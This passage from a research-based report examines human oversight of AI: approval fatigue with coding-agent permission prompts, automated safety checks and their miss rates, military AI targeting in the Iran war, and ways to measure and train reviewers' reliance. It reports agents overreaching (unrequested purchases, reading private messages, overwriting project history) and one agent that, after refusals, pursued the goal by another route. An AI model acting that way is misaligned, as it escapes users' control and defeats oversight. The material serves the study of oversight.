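In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated the same trade-off with 125 actions that a coding agent might take, many of them deliberately hard to judge. An AI model scores each action for risk, and the system refers those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain number of requests. After that, reliability drops by two percentage points with each request until it reaches 20%.

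| Requests before the reviewer tires | Safest share of actions to refer | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if the system refers everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The simulation involved no human participants, and Turan says the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. The percentages let through are also high because the risk scores were poor on such hard cases. An office therefore can't use the simulation to determine how many requests are too many. That would require measuring how quickly real reviewers' performance declines.

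### What users of Claude Code approve

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask by default before it ran commands or changed files. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved 97% of these permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented.

An approval rate of 97% doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if one in 100 deserved refusal. The figure for plans shows that the same users do push back, but people reject plans for many reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring a different design. The users' settings are more telling. Nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and most of those rules allowed practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks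 switched off.

Some weak review is a reasonable response to bad prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of problems with agents and files, found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything, so reading the prompt more carefully would not have helped.

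Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%). Anthropic's automated check, a separate AI model that reviews each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat.

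The published counts also show that the testers would have added little to the automated check. Both stopped 137 of the commands, the check stopped 800 that the testers did not, and the testers stopped six that the check missed. Together they would have caught 943, or 89.6%. Testers caught only 5% of the 116 commands that the check missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

The 13.6% catch rate may not hold for developers in general. Anthropic sells Claude Code and has a commercial interest in a product that interrupts less. The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted a database. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what, which may have made them hurry through the coding or take more care than usual. The fall from 17% to 5% may be partly due to who reached 50 prompts, since people who click quickly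 get there sooner. Still, even at three times the testers' rate, developers would catch only 41%.

The 89% probably overstates real-world performance too, because the commands were clearly dangerous. Real agents more often go wrong by doing a bit more than the user wanted. Anthropic's earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the check missed 17% of 52 real actions of this kind. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The same post says that switching to the automated check is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

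### Rules that users write in advance

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, compared five commercial agents with 21 proposals from researchers. They found that the commercial agents often make users choose between constant prompts and an automated reviewer they can hardly control. Letting users write their own rules seems to avoid both problems, since a person would decide once, calmly, and the software would apply that decision every time.

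Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven went beyond them, such as buying a 25-dollar lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

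| | Approve each action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts for unrequested actions that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The rules cut prompts by 40% but blocked the fewest unrequested actions. After adjustment, the share blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower than with approval of each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points lower than with automated review. Only the difference from approving each action remained reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

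Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which put off the decision until the agent was about to act. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when prompted, and 15 ran under an "allow" rule. Even for private information, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", although "never" would have blocked every unrequested action and no necessary ones. They couldn't have known that in advance, and "ask" must have seemed prudent.

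It is less clear why people with their own rules approved more often when asked. Part of the reason may be that cautious people chose "never" and stopped seeing prompts, leaving more permissive people to answer them. This can't fully explain the result, because more unrequested actions went ahead in total. Setting a rule may also have made people feel that they had already been careful. Yan's data aren't enough to determine the cause. Participants in all three groups reported a similarly strong sense of control, so asking users whether they feel in control would not have revealed the difference between the groups.

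The automated reviewer referred all seven unrequested actions to the participant, but participants approved 46% of them. When a check leaves the decision to a person, it can prevent only the actions that person rejects.

The experiment has limits. Yan added 19 people to the rules group after random assignment had ended, though the results without them were similar. The day was simulated, and participants may have welcomed some of the milder "overreach", since all 31 people in the rules group whom the agent asked about phoning the airport said yes. The experiment also doesn't test fatigue, because 18 prompts are too few to tire anyone. Seven of the 18 actions went too far, a much higher share than in ordinary use. The good result for approving each action might well not hold over a week of real prompts.

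### What practitioners say they do

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they handle permission requests, then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions on permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but the requests were all similar, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another complained that having to click every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a fast tool.

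These answers come from volunteers describing their own habits, so they probably overstate how carefully people review requests. The 48% looks high compared with the testers who missed six out of seven dangerous commands. But the answers also suggest that people focus their attention fairly sensibly. About 77% check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely, and 64% look harder at a request they didn't expect. This works as long as the danger is visible in the request.

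Salerno and colleagues conclude that agents that learn from their users could misread repeated approvals. If someone has approved the same kind of request 50 times, an agent might infer that they want it approved automatically, but they may have been tired or running late. One interviewee on a three-hour deadline had stopped reading the requests. Refusals are ambiguous too. After an interviewee turned down several requests, the agent stopped asking and carried on another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route respected the refusal. The researchers want prompts to distinguish "don't do this" from "don't try to achieve this by any route".

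### Alternatives to asking every time

Designers have at least five ways to ask less often. The evidence for them is uneven.

| Remedy | When the person decides | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a plan | Once, before the work starts | Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans | The steps may depart from the plan |
| Group similar requests | Once per group | Users ask for it, but nobody has measured the catch rate | One bad item can hide among good ones |
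| Undo | Only if something looks wrong | Researchers propose it, without a test | Some actions are irreversible |
| Standing rules | Once per type of action | Fewer prompts, less protection | People choose "ask", or write rules that are too broad |
| Automated check that escalates | Only where the check objects | 89% of planted commands, against 13.6% for testers | Nobody sees what the check misses |

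Users are well suited to reviewing an agent's plan because they know their own goals better than the agent does. But approving a plan doesn't protect against a badly executed step. Confirming a few intermediate stages may be a reasonable compromise. In an experiment that Salerno and colleagues cite, 48 participants preferred this to a single confirmation at the end, when one early mistake can mean starting again.

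Grouping requests helps only if the person uses the time saved to check each group. Someone with 100 seconds for 50 requests has two seconds for each. If the requests are sorted into five groups of ten, the person has 20 seconds per group, which is enough to notice that nine files are temporary and one is not. If they open only one file in that group and approve the rest unseen, they have a one-in-ten chance of finding the file that isn't temporary. The software should therefore group only requests that are alike in the ways that matter, such as where the files are and whether a backup exists.

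For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, and an option to undo the action afterwards. This puts the operator on the loop, so it depends on someone noticing the mistake, but it removes the many requests where a mistake would do little harm. Salerno and colleagues would also have each prompt state whether and how the action can be reversed. An agent hardly needs permission to delete a folder it can restore, but it does need permission to send a letter to a claimant, because the letter can't be unsent.

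Yan also suggests narrower rules. If a user keeps approving messages to one colleague, the software could offer a rule that approves those messages automatically, and still ask about messages to anyone else. Requiring the user to confirm the rule partly addresses the worry about treating habit as preference, though a tired user may confirm the rule too.

Automated checks have the best measured results, but Anthropic's involved a trade-off between false alarms and misses. A fast first stage blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of real cases of overreach. A slower second look at the blocked actions cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but misclassified the action as approved by the user. For instance, a request to "clean up" code doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

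When the check blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer alternative. The user must step in after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. This limits interruptions, but based on Yan's evidence, a person who gets an escalated request may still approve it without careful review. Including the check's specific objection would help distinguish the request from a routine prompt. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the actions themselves.

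These remedies work better in combination. The claims office could block some actions, such as deleting a claimant's file, and let reversible ones run with an undo period. An automated check could screen the rest, leaving clerks a handful of requests a day. Each would concern an irreversible action, and a larger share would deserve refusal, which would counter both the habit of approving and the tendency to miss problems that rarely appear.

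### Oversight as a job

Reviewing AI output would still be boring with fewer requests, and bored people check badly. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran workshops with four groups of three people with grading experience. Each had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system's grades for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer.

Most participants began by regrading every answer and comparing their mark with the AI's, partly because the material looked like a stack of exams and brought back old habits. They later judged this inefficient, and some felt frustrated, bored or useless. When the four groups then designed their own interfaces, two left out the accept and reject buttons for individual answers and kept only a button to finish the task. All four sorted or grouped the answers so that they could concentrate on the ones that mattered,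 such as those from students just below the pass mark. Preventing an unfair fail gave one participant a sense of purpose that checking every mark had not.

Removing the accept button takes away the thing people click without thinking. It also removes any record that someone looked at a particular case, so it wouldn't suit decisions that the law reserves for an official. The groups only sketched their designs on paper, so nobody knows whether the designs would help people catch more errors.

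The later study by Faas and colleagues followed eight university tutors for three months. Besides their normal teaching, the tutors read at least five conversations a week between students and an AI learning assistant, and wrote feedback on how it should have behaved. They had plenty of freedom and a manageable workload, but they found the task repetitive and couldn't tell whether their feedback changed anything. The team used the feedback to adjust the assistant only once, in week nine, because the lecturer wanted to check its quality first.

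At that point the researchers also changed the interface. Tutors liked a filter that let them choose which conversations to review, and a page where they could share odd ones with each other. In questionnaires, seven of the eight reported a greater sense of mastery afterwards. The tutors still had doubts about whether their work had any effect, and they still disagreed about what the assistant was supposed to do. One noticed that they had treated the same behaviour as a problem in one chat and as the opposite in another. Changing the display can't resolve this disagreement, because someone in charge has to decide what counts as an error.

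The study covered eight tutors and about three weeks of the new interface, so it can suggest causes but not measure effects. It didn't count how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors caught, and it was too short to show how scrutiny changes over many months. But an organisation can apply the main lesson with little effort by telling reviewers what happened after they objected. For example, a clerk who learns that last week's three corrections got three families their rent money has a reason to read the next file.

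### Time per decision in military targeting

The consequences of a hurried approval were far worse in the US war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours using the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled platform that combines intelligence and recommends targets. They struck more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) cites a Center for Strategic and International Studies estimate of 300 to 500 targets a day after the third week.

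The commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said in March that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot and that AI cut work that had taken hours or days to seconds, DefenseScoop reported. Both statements can be true, but they don't show how long a person looked at each target.

The time available to review each target depends on the number of staff as well as the pace. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, and 13,000 in 38 days is one about every four minutes, but many people work in parallel. Planners may also have approved much of the first day's list before the war began. AI can reduce the number of staff needed. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes an earlier demonstration in which 20 people using Maven did targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. If 20 people working 12-hour shifts handled 400 targets a day, they would have 36 minutes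 of staff time for each, to cover everything from finding the target to choosing the weapon. With 2,000 people, it would be 60 hours. These staffing figures are illustrative, since the military has not said how many people reviewed targets in Iran.

Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, told Newsweek that the time operators have to review the intelligence on a target is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow, though he offered no measurements (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). The strike on a girls' school in Minab on the first day of the Iran war, the case critics cite most, killed more than 150 people, at least 120 of them children. Pentagon investigators found that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI contributed, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold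 report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

That finding doesn't establish approval fatigue, because a rested reviewer with time to spare could also approve a strike based on an old photograph if the screen didn't show its age. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told Newsweek that such deaths often come from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI can speed up these errors if it just copies existing practice. He considers checking the results of strikes more important than whether a person or a machine decides.

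Outsiders cannot judge the review without knowing how many targets each person saw in a shift, how long they spent on each, and how many they rejected. None of these figures is public. The Pentagon had not released its report on Minab by 26 November 2026, so it remains unknown whether the people who approved that strike had too little time or the wrong information.

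## Measuring attention and calibrated trust

The most important thing for an organisation to know about an interface is whether the people using it can tell good recommendations from bad ones. In a military review, the minutes spent per target and the share of targets rejected would show how hurried the review was, but not whether the reviewers could make that distinction. To find out, the organisation can measure how operators feel about the AI system, what they do with its advice and what they notice. Good results on one of these measures don't guarantee good results on the others.

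### Trust as an attitude

Lee and See provide the usual standard for well-placed trust, which includes two kinds of specificity besides calibration and resolution. Functional specificity means that trust differs between parts of a system. A clerk may have good reason to trust the software's reading of payslips but doubt its fraud assessments. Temporal specificity means that trust follows short-term changes in capability. If the payroll feed fails on Tuesday morning, the clerk's trust in the income figures should fall that morning and recover after the repair.

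A single question about how much clerks trust the system can't reveal any of this. The office could instead ask clerks how many of 100 refusals they expect to be right, separately for salaried and self-employed claimants, and compare their answers with its records. A clerk who says 95 for both, when the true figures are 99 and 85, has poor resolution.

Most questionnaires ask people to rate general statements such as "I think I can trust the AI", and the ratings predict behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people's ratings of their own reliance explained 18% of the variation in how often they followed the AI's advice. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected more of its failures (53.4%) than low scorers did (18.7%). Ratings can help explain why operators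 ignore a system, but they can't show that operators catch its errors.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance rates

Behaviour is easier to judge when the right answers are known. The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong recommendations that an operator accepts, which equals 1 minus the catch rate. The under-reliance rate is the share of right recommendations that the operator rejects.

Suppose the office tests two clerks on the same 200 old claims. The AI system's recommendation is right for 160 and wrong for 40. Each claim has only two possible answers, pay or refuse, so a clerk who rejects a wrong recommendation gets the claim right.

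| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 152 of 160 | 128 of 160 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 24 of 40 | 32 of 40 |
| Share of all recommendations accepted | 88% | 80% |
| Over-reliance rate | 60% | 80% |
| Under-reliance rate | 5% | 20% |
| Final decisions that are right | 84% | 68% |

Operator B accepts right and wrong recommendations at the same rate, although B's trust looks perfectly calibrated because B accepts 80% of the recommendations and 80% of them are right. B could do as well by rejecting every fifth recommendation unread, and makes the results worse than the AI's own 80%. Operator A accepts more recommendations than the AI's accuracy would justify, but improves on that 80% by rejecting wrong recommendations eight times as often as right ones.

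Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, work out how little an acceptance rate reveals. With *q* for the AI's accuracy and *a* for the share of recommendations accepted, an operator who can't tell right from wrong will on average decide correctly in a share

*aq* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*)

of cases. For B this gives 68%. Other operators who also accept 80% could score anywhere from 60% to 100%, depending on which recommendations they reject.

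By the same reasoning, an operator who accepts less than 2*q* − 1 of the recommendations can't be more accurate than the AI alone. In the claims office, where the AI is right 98% of the time, this minimum acceptance rate is 96%. A clerk who overturns more than 40 of 1,000 recommendations therefore lowers accuracy, even if they include all 20 of the AI's errors. Overturning that many may still be worthwhile if a wrong refusal does much more harm than a wrong payment.

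The office should report the two rates separately, because accuracy can rise even when people don't reject more of the wrong advice, as happened in the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues.

### Judgments before and after advice

An over-reliance rate doesn't show whether the AI caused the mistake, because the operator might have made the same one alone. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, propose asking people to decide, showing them the advice, and letting them decide again. They count only the cases where the first decision and the advice differ and one of them is right, which gives two measures:

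- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switches to the right answer, among those where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person keeps the right answer, among those where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong.

Suppose operator A judged the 200 claims before seeing the AI's advice. A was wrong on 40 of the 160 claims that the AI got right, and switched to the AI's answer on 32 of them, so A's relative AI reliance is 80%. A was right on 20 of the 40 claims that the AI got wrong, and kept the right answer on 16, so A's relative self-reliance is also 80%. Of the 24 wrong recommendations that A accepted, A switched from a right answer on only four and had already made the same mistake on the other 20. Warning A about automation bias would do little to prevent those 20 mistakes, but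 teaching A more about benefit rules might help.

Researchers have not settled on one approach. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies. Ten used the plain rates, ten used Schemmer's before-and-after measures, and two classified each case by whether the AI's influence was beneficial or harmful. If the person and the AI are both wrong and the person doesn't change the answer, the plain rates count over-reliance, while Schemmer's measures leave the case out. An office needs the plain rates to judge how well it protects claimants, who lose their money whether or not the clerk would have made the same mistake alone. Schemmer's measures are more useful for finding the cause. Twenty of the 22 studies tested novices, so it is less clear how experienced operators would score.

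Schemmer and colleagues tried their measures on 200 people, who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was right on half of them. Some participants also saw which words had influenced the AI.

| | Advice only | Advice with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
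| Trust rating, out of 7 | 4.45 | 4.40 |

The highlighting made people more willing to take right advice (*p* = 0.05) but hardly changed their trust ratings, so a questionnaire alone would have missed the effect. Without highlighting, people kept their first answer 71.9% of the time when it was right and 70.4% of the time when it was wrong. These rates are so close that they seem mostly to reflect a habit of sticking to the first answer, although Schemmer and colleagues take the 71.9% as a sign that people recognised wrong advice fairly well. With highlighting, the rates were 69.5% and 61.1%, which is some evidence that people could tell right advice from wrong.

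The two measures can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations based on features alone, but lower relative self-reliance than giving no explanation. The examples may simply have made the advice more persuasive.

Schoeffer and colleagues point out that asking for a decision first has drawbacks. Many real jobs don't include an independent first decision, and people may cling to an answer once they have given it. If clerks normally see the recommendation at once, the test measures a different interface from the one they use. The office could instead have other clerks judge the same claims with no AI, which shows how hard the claims are without changing how anyone works.

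### Separating ability from willingness

Clerks may miss errors because they can't recognise them or because they are reluctant to object. The bell-curve model of detection used earlier for rare errors can separate these causes. Let *H* be the share of wrong recommendations that the clerk rejects, *F* the share of right ones that the clerk rejects, and *z* the function that converts a share into a position on the bell curve. Then

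*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

Sensitivity, *d′*, measures how well an operator tells wrong cases from right ones, and 0 means not at all. The criterion, *c*, is higher when the operator needs more evidence before objecting. Operator A has a *d′* of 1.39 and a *c* of 0.95, while Operator B has a *d′* of 0 and a *c* of 0.84. They are about equally reluctant to object, but only A has any ability to pick the right cases. Urging B to object more often would only produce more random objections.

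Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, used these measures with 290 people who judged whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. The simulated AI was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly among people who got recommendations, people who got no AI help, and people who could explore the evidence without a recommendation. But those who got recommendations wanted less evidence before accepting that a theme was present. Their criterion was 0.19 to 0.34 below the baseline of 1.16, depending on the design. Experience with the task improved sensitivity but did not prevent this shift.

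Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias, though people still leaned towards saying no. Whether it does harm depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. In a fraud inquiry, the same shift would mean more false accusations and fewer missed frauds, with similar accuracy overall. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) shows with a similar model that a tendency to accept advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person and can worsen them when the person is more accurate.

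In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) measure how much each weakness reduces performance. They compare the operator with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and chooses between the operator's answer and the AI's. Suppose a clerk and the AI disagree on 100 claims. The AI is right on 54 of the 60 with complete records, and the clerk is right on 30 of the 40 with missing records. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI when records are complete and the clerk when they are missing, and so gets 84 right.

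A clerk who follows the AI on 60 randomly chosen claims gets about 53 right. This clerk follows the AI as often as the ideal decision-maker does, so the entire loss of 31 comes from choosing the wrong claims (discrimination loss). A clerk who follows it on 90 randomly chosen claims gets about 61 right. Following it on the best 90 would get 69 right, so this clerk loses 15 by following the AI too often (reliance loss) and 8 by choosing the wrong claims.

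The remedies differ too. If people misjudge the AI's accuracy, Guo and colleagues suggest telling them its measured accuracy. If people fail to use the information in front of them, better displays, incentives or forcing functions may help.

### Gaze, response time and paused simulations

Reliance measures show that a clerk missed an error, but not which step in the process failed. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes between whether the relevant cue was available in time and whether the person could detect it. The office should therefore first check whether the screen showed the cue, such as the date of the payroll data. If it didn't, measuring the clerk's attention won't explain the mistake.

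An eye tracker records where people look, for how long, and how soon after something changes. It can show that a clerk never looked at the date, but not whether a clerk who did look understood it. People can also miss what is directly in front of them, as pilots did when using head-up displays. The tracker doesn't capture what people hear or notice from the corner of the eye, and a long look can mean either careful reading or confusion.

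Response time is easier to collect because most software already logs it. If a clerk approves a refusal two seconds after opening it, the clerk can't have read three documents. But a longer time is weak evidence of a better decision. The clerk may have been on the phone, and even time spent on the evidence may not improve accuracy. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people took 28.9 seconds on average with a plain recommendation and 48.5 seconds when they explored the evidence without one, but accuracy did not differ significantly.

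Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests understanding more directly. Researchers pause a simulation at moments the operator can't predict, blank the screens, and ask questions based on a goal-directed task analysis. The questions cover all three levels of situation awareness. For example, researchers might ask a clerk how old the payroll data is, whether that affects the current refusal, and what will happen to the claimant if the letter goes out today. They then compare the answers with the true state of the simulation.

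Researchers have to allow for guessing when they score the answers. If 70% of clerks correctly answer a yes-or-no question, perhaps only 40% knew, because half of the other 60% would guess right. The blank screen makes SAGAT partly a test of memory, so a clerk who knows where to find the date may score badly. Some researchers leave the display on and time the answers instead. Either way, the questions may lead operators to watch for things they would otherwise ignore, and researchers can't ask about a cue that nobody thought of. Pausing is impossible in most live work, so SAGAT mainly suits simulators.

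### Seeded errors

The most direct way to test an interface is to plant known errors among an operator's cases and count how many the operator stops. Airport security software does this by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags, and the dangerous command that Anthropic showed its testers was also a planted error. In live work, the office needs a reliable way to cancel a planted refusal before the letter goes out. It must also count the correct recommendations that clerks reject, because a clerk who rejected everything would stop every planted error.

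Seeding errors raises the base rate, and people catch a larger share of errors when errors are common. Suppose a clerk sees 200 refusals a day, of which four are wrong, and the office adds ten seeded errors, raising the base rate from 2% to 6.7%. In the earlier bell-curve model with *d* = 2, a clerk who adjusts fully to the new rate catches 37% of errors instead of 17%. The office would then report more than double the catch rate its clerks achieve without the test.

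With one seeded error a day, the model gives a catch rate of 20%, which is much closer to the truth, but collecting 40 results then takes 40 working days. If the clerk catches eight of the 40 errors, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate still runs from about 10% to 35%. The office could also keep the higher seeding rate permanently. The measured catch rate would then apply to clerks' actual working conditions, and claimants might benefit from the extra vigilance.

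Seeded errors also include only mistakes that somebody thought of, and they may be easier to spot than real ones. The office can reduce this problem by copying errors found on appeal, although these exclude errors that no claimant challenged.

### Measuring change over repeated exposure

A clerk who does well in a one-morning test may do worse after three months with the same system. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 trials and found that only 51 examined whether the effect changed with exposure or persisted after the assistance ended. The median number of decisions per person was 28, which is less than 15 minutes of work at 29 seconds a claim.

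They propose measuring four effects. Suppose that in the tenth week of a trial, clerks who have never had the AI decide 80% of claims correctly. Clerks who get it for the first time that week score 88%, and clerks who have had it throughout score 83%. Clerks who had it for nine weeks and then lost it score 76%.

| Effect | Comparison | Result in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First use against no use | +8 |
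| Habituation | Ten weeks of use against first use | −5 |
| Global | Ten weeks of use against no use | +3 |
| Skilling | Losing the AI after nine weeks against no use | −4 |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. A single-session trial measures only the immediate effect, so it could show a gain of eight points for this office when the lasting gain is three. It could also understate the lasting gain if clerks do worse at first and improve once they learn to use the system. In that case, Wang and Baiocchi recommend realistic practice before clerks handle real cases.

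A negative habituation effect may occur because clerks started to accept everything, or because they became annoyed and started to ignore the system. Wang and Baiocchi suggest follow-up interviews to find the cause. Comparing over-reliance and under-reliance rates in the first week with those in the tenth would also help distinguish the two.

To estimate all four effects, they propose a "stepped double wedge" trial, which randomly assigns operators to have the AI throughout, never have it, gain it partway through, or start with it and lose it partway through. The gains and losses are staggered so that every week includes new users, long-term users, people who have just lost the AI and people who never had it. A ten-week trial needs 20 schedules.

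A common alternative is to show the AI's advice on a random selection of each person's cases, but this gives everyone only partial exposure. Suppose the AI is right on 80% of pay-or-refuse claims, and long exposure makes clerks 20 percentage points more likely to agree with it, whether or not it is right. On average, five extra agreements correct four decisions and spoil one, so full exposure raises accuracy by 12 points. If clerks who see advice on only half their claims become only 10 points more likely to agree, a long trial underestimates this gain by 6 points.

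In this example, growing automation bias raises accuracy but also increases the share of wrong recommendations that clerks accept by 20 percentage points, so the trial should record the catch rate as well as accuracy.

The main drawback of the double wedge is the number of people it needs. Wang and Baiocchi compared it with randomising each case in simulations of growing automation bias. The double wedge estimated the average global effect more accurately only with at least 175 decision-makers when exposure had a strong effect, and about 3,700 when the effect was weak. Comparing people who always have the AI with people who never do takes fewer participants, but it can't separate the other three effects. The double wedge also assumes that the AI stays the same during the trial, which rules out many language models because they adapt to their users. It further assumes that operators don't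 influence each other, but clerks who share an office do, so researchers may have to randomise whole offices.

An office with four clerks can't run such a trial, but it can give each clerk a few seeded claims every month from the day the system arrives and track both reliance rates. It might then notice if its clerks began to miss more errors, though without a comparison group it couldn't tell whether the AI or a new kind of claim had caused the change.

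## Training operators through practice with the interface

Experiments suggest that encountering a system's mistakes changes operators' behaviour much more than being warned about them. Yet when an office finds that its clerks accept most of the wrong recommendations, it usually responds with a briefing, in which a trainer explains that the system makes mistakes and tells everyone to check its work.

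### What practice can teach

Suppose the claims system misjudges income from seasonal jobs. A briefing can mention this, but a clerk who works through several such claims learns to tell them apart from similar claims that the system handles well. The clerk also learns where the error shows on the screen. For example, the recommendation may look normal while the payslips in the second tab stop in September.

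Operators also learn from practice how long a check takes. Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. A clerk who has never compared pay dates may guess that it takes five minutes and skip it, but after doing it ten times will know that it takes 20 seconds.

Operators learn these lessons slowly from ordinary work because errors are rare. At a 2% error rate, a clerk who handles 40 recommendations has a 45% chance of encountering no errors, and may not notice one that does occur. In training, the office can give the clerk 40 closed claims, ten of them with wrong recommendations, and provide the right answer after each claim.

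### Meeting failures in training

Much of the evidence comes from AutoCAMS, a simulated spacecraft life support system that researchers in Berlin used in a series of experiments. The system controls oxygen, pressure and other cabin conditions automatically. When part of it fails, an automated aid raises an alarm, names the fault and recommends a repair. Operators can check the aid by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which then appears for ten seconds. The researchers know from these clicks what each operator opened.

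In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared a warning alone with a warning plus experience of a diagnostic aid's failures. They warned all 23 engineering students in the study that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For about half the students, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training, and the experimenter told them which faults they had detected. For the others, the aid worked perfectly during training.

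In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Among students who had only received the warning, 80% also missed it, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures in training. The second group had also requested information more often while the aid reported no problem, 19 times a minute compared with 14.

The gap closed when the aid missed another fault later in the test, which 22% of the warned group and 18% of the trained group overlooked. The warned students had apparently learned much the same lesson from a single failure during the test. In a benefits office, the first failure may cost somebody a month's rent, so it is better for clerks to experience it in training.

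The training did not protect students when the aid failed in a different way. At the end of the test, the aid gave a false diagnosis, and 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, with little difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper that showed the opposite pattern. Trainees who had encountered false diagnoses later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than trainees who had only been warned about them, but they did not monitor the system more closely when the aid was silent.

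Clerks who have practised on wrong recommendations may still miss claims that the system should have flagged but didn't. Bahner and colleagues see a good side to this, because it shows that people can trust one function of a system and doubt another. But training therefore has to include failures of every function the operators rely on.

Two years later, *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey) tested whether one early failure by the aid still protects people after the aid has worked well for a while. The 88 students first had to pass a test of finding faults by hand. The aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a false one. Half the students had also received a false diagnosis at the start of the session.

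Of the 44 students for whom the aid failed early, 2 (4.5%) accepted the false diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 (20.4%) who had no early failure. The number of correct diagnoses in between made no significant difference. Over the longer sessions, students without an early failure came to trust the aid more as it kept working. Those who had experienced an early failure trusted it less, and their trust recovered slowly.

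The early failure had a surprisingly small effect on how much students checked. In the longer sessions, students who experienced it opened 97% of the information they needed to verify each diagnosis, compared with 92% in the other group, and took no longer on average. The difference between the groups may lie partly in how attentively they read. Of the 11 students who accepted the final false diagnosis, five had opened everything they needed to reject it, and four of those seem to have taken in little of what they saw. In a log of clicks, these four would have looked like careful checkers. Trainers can find such people by asking them, right after a check, what the document said.

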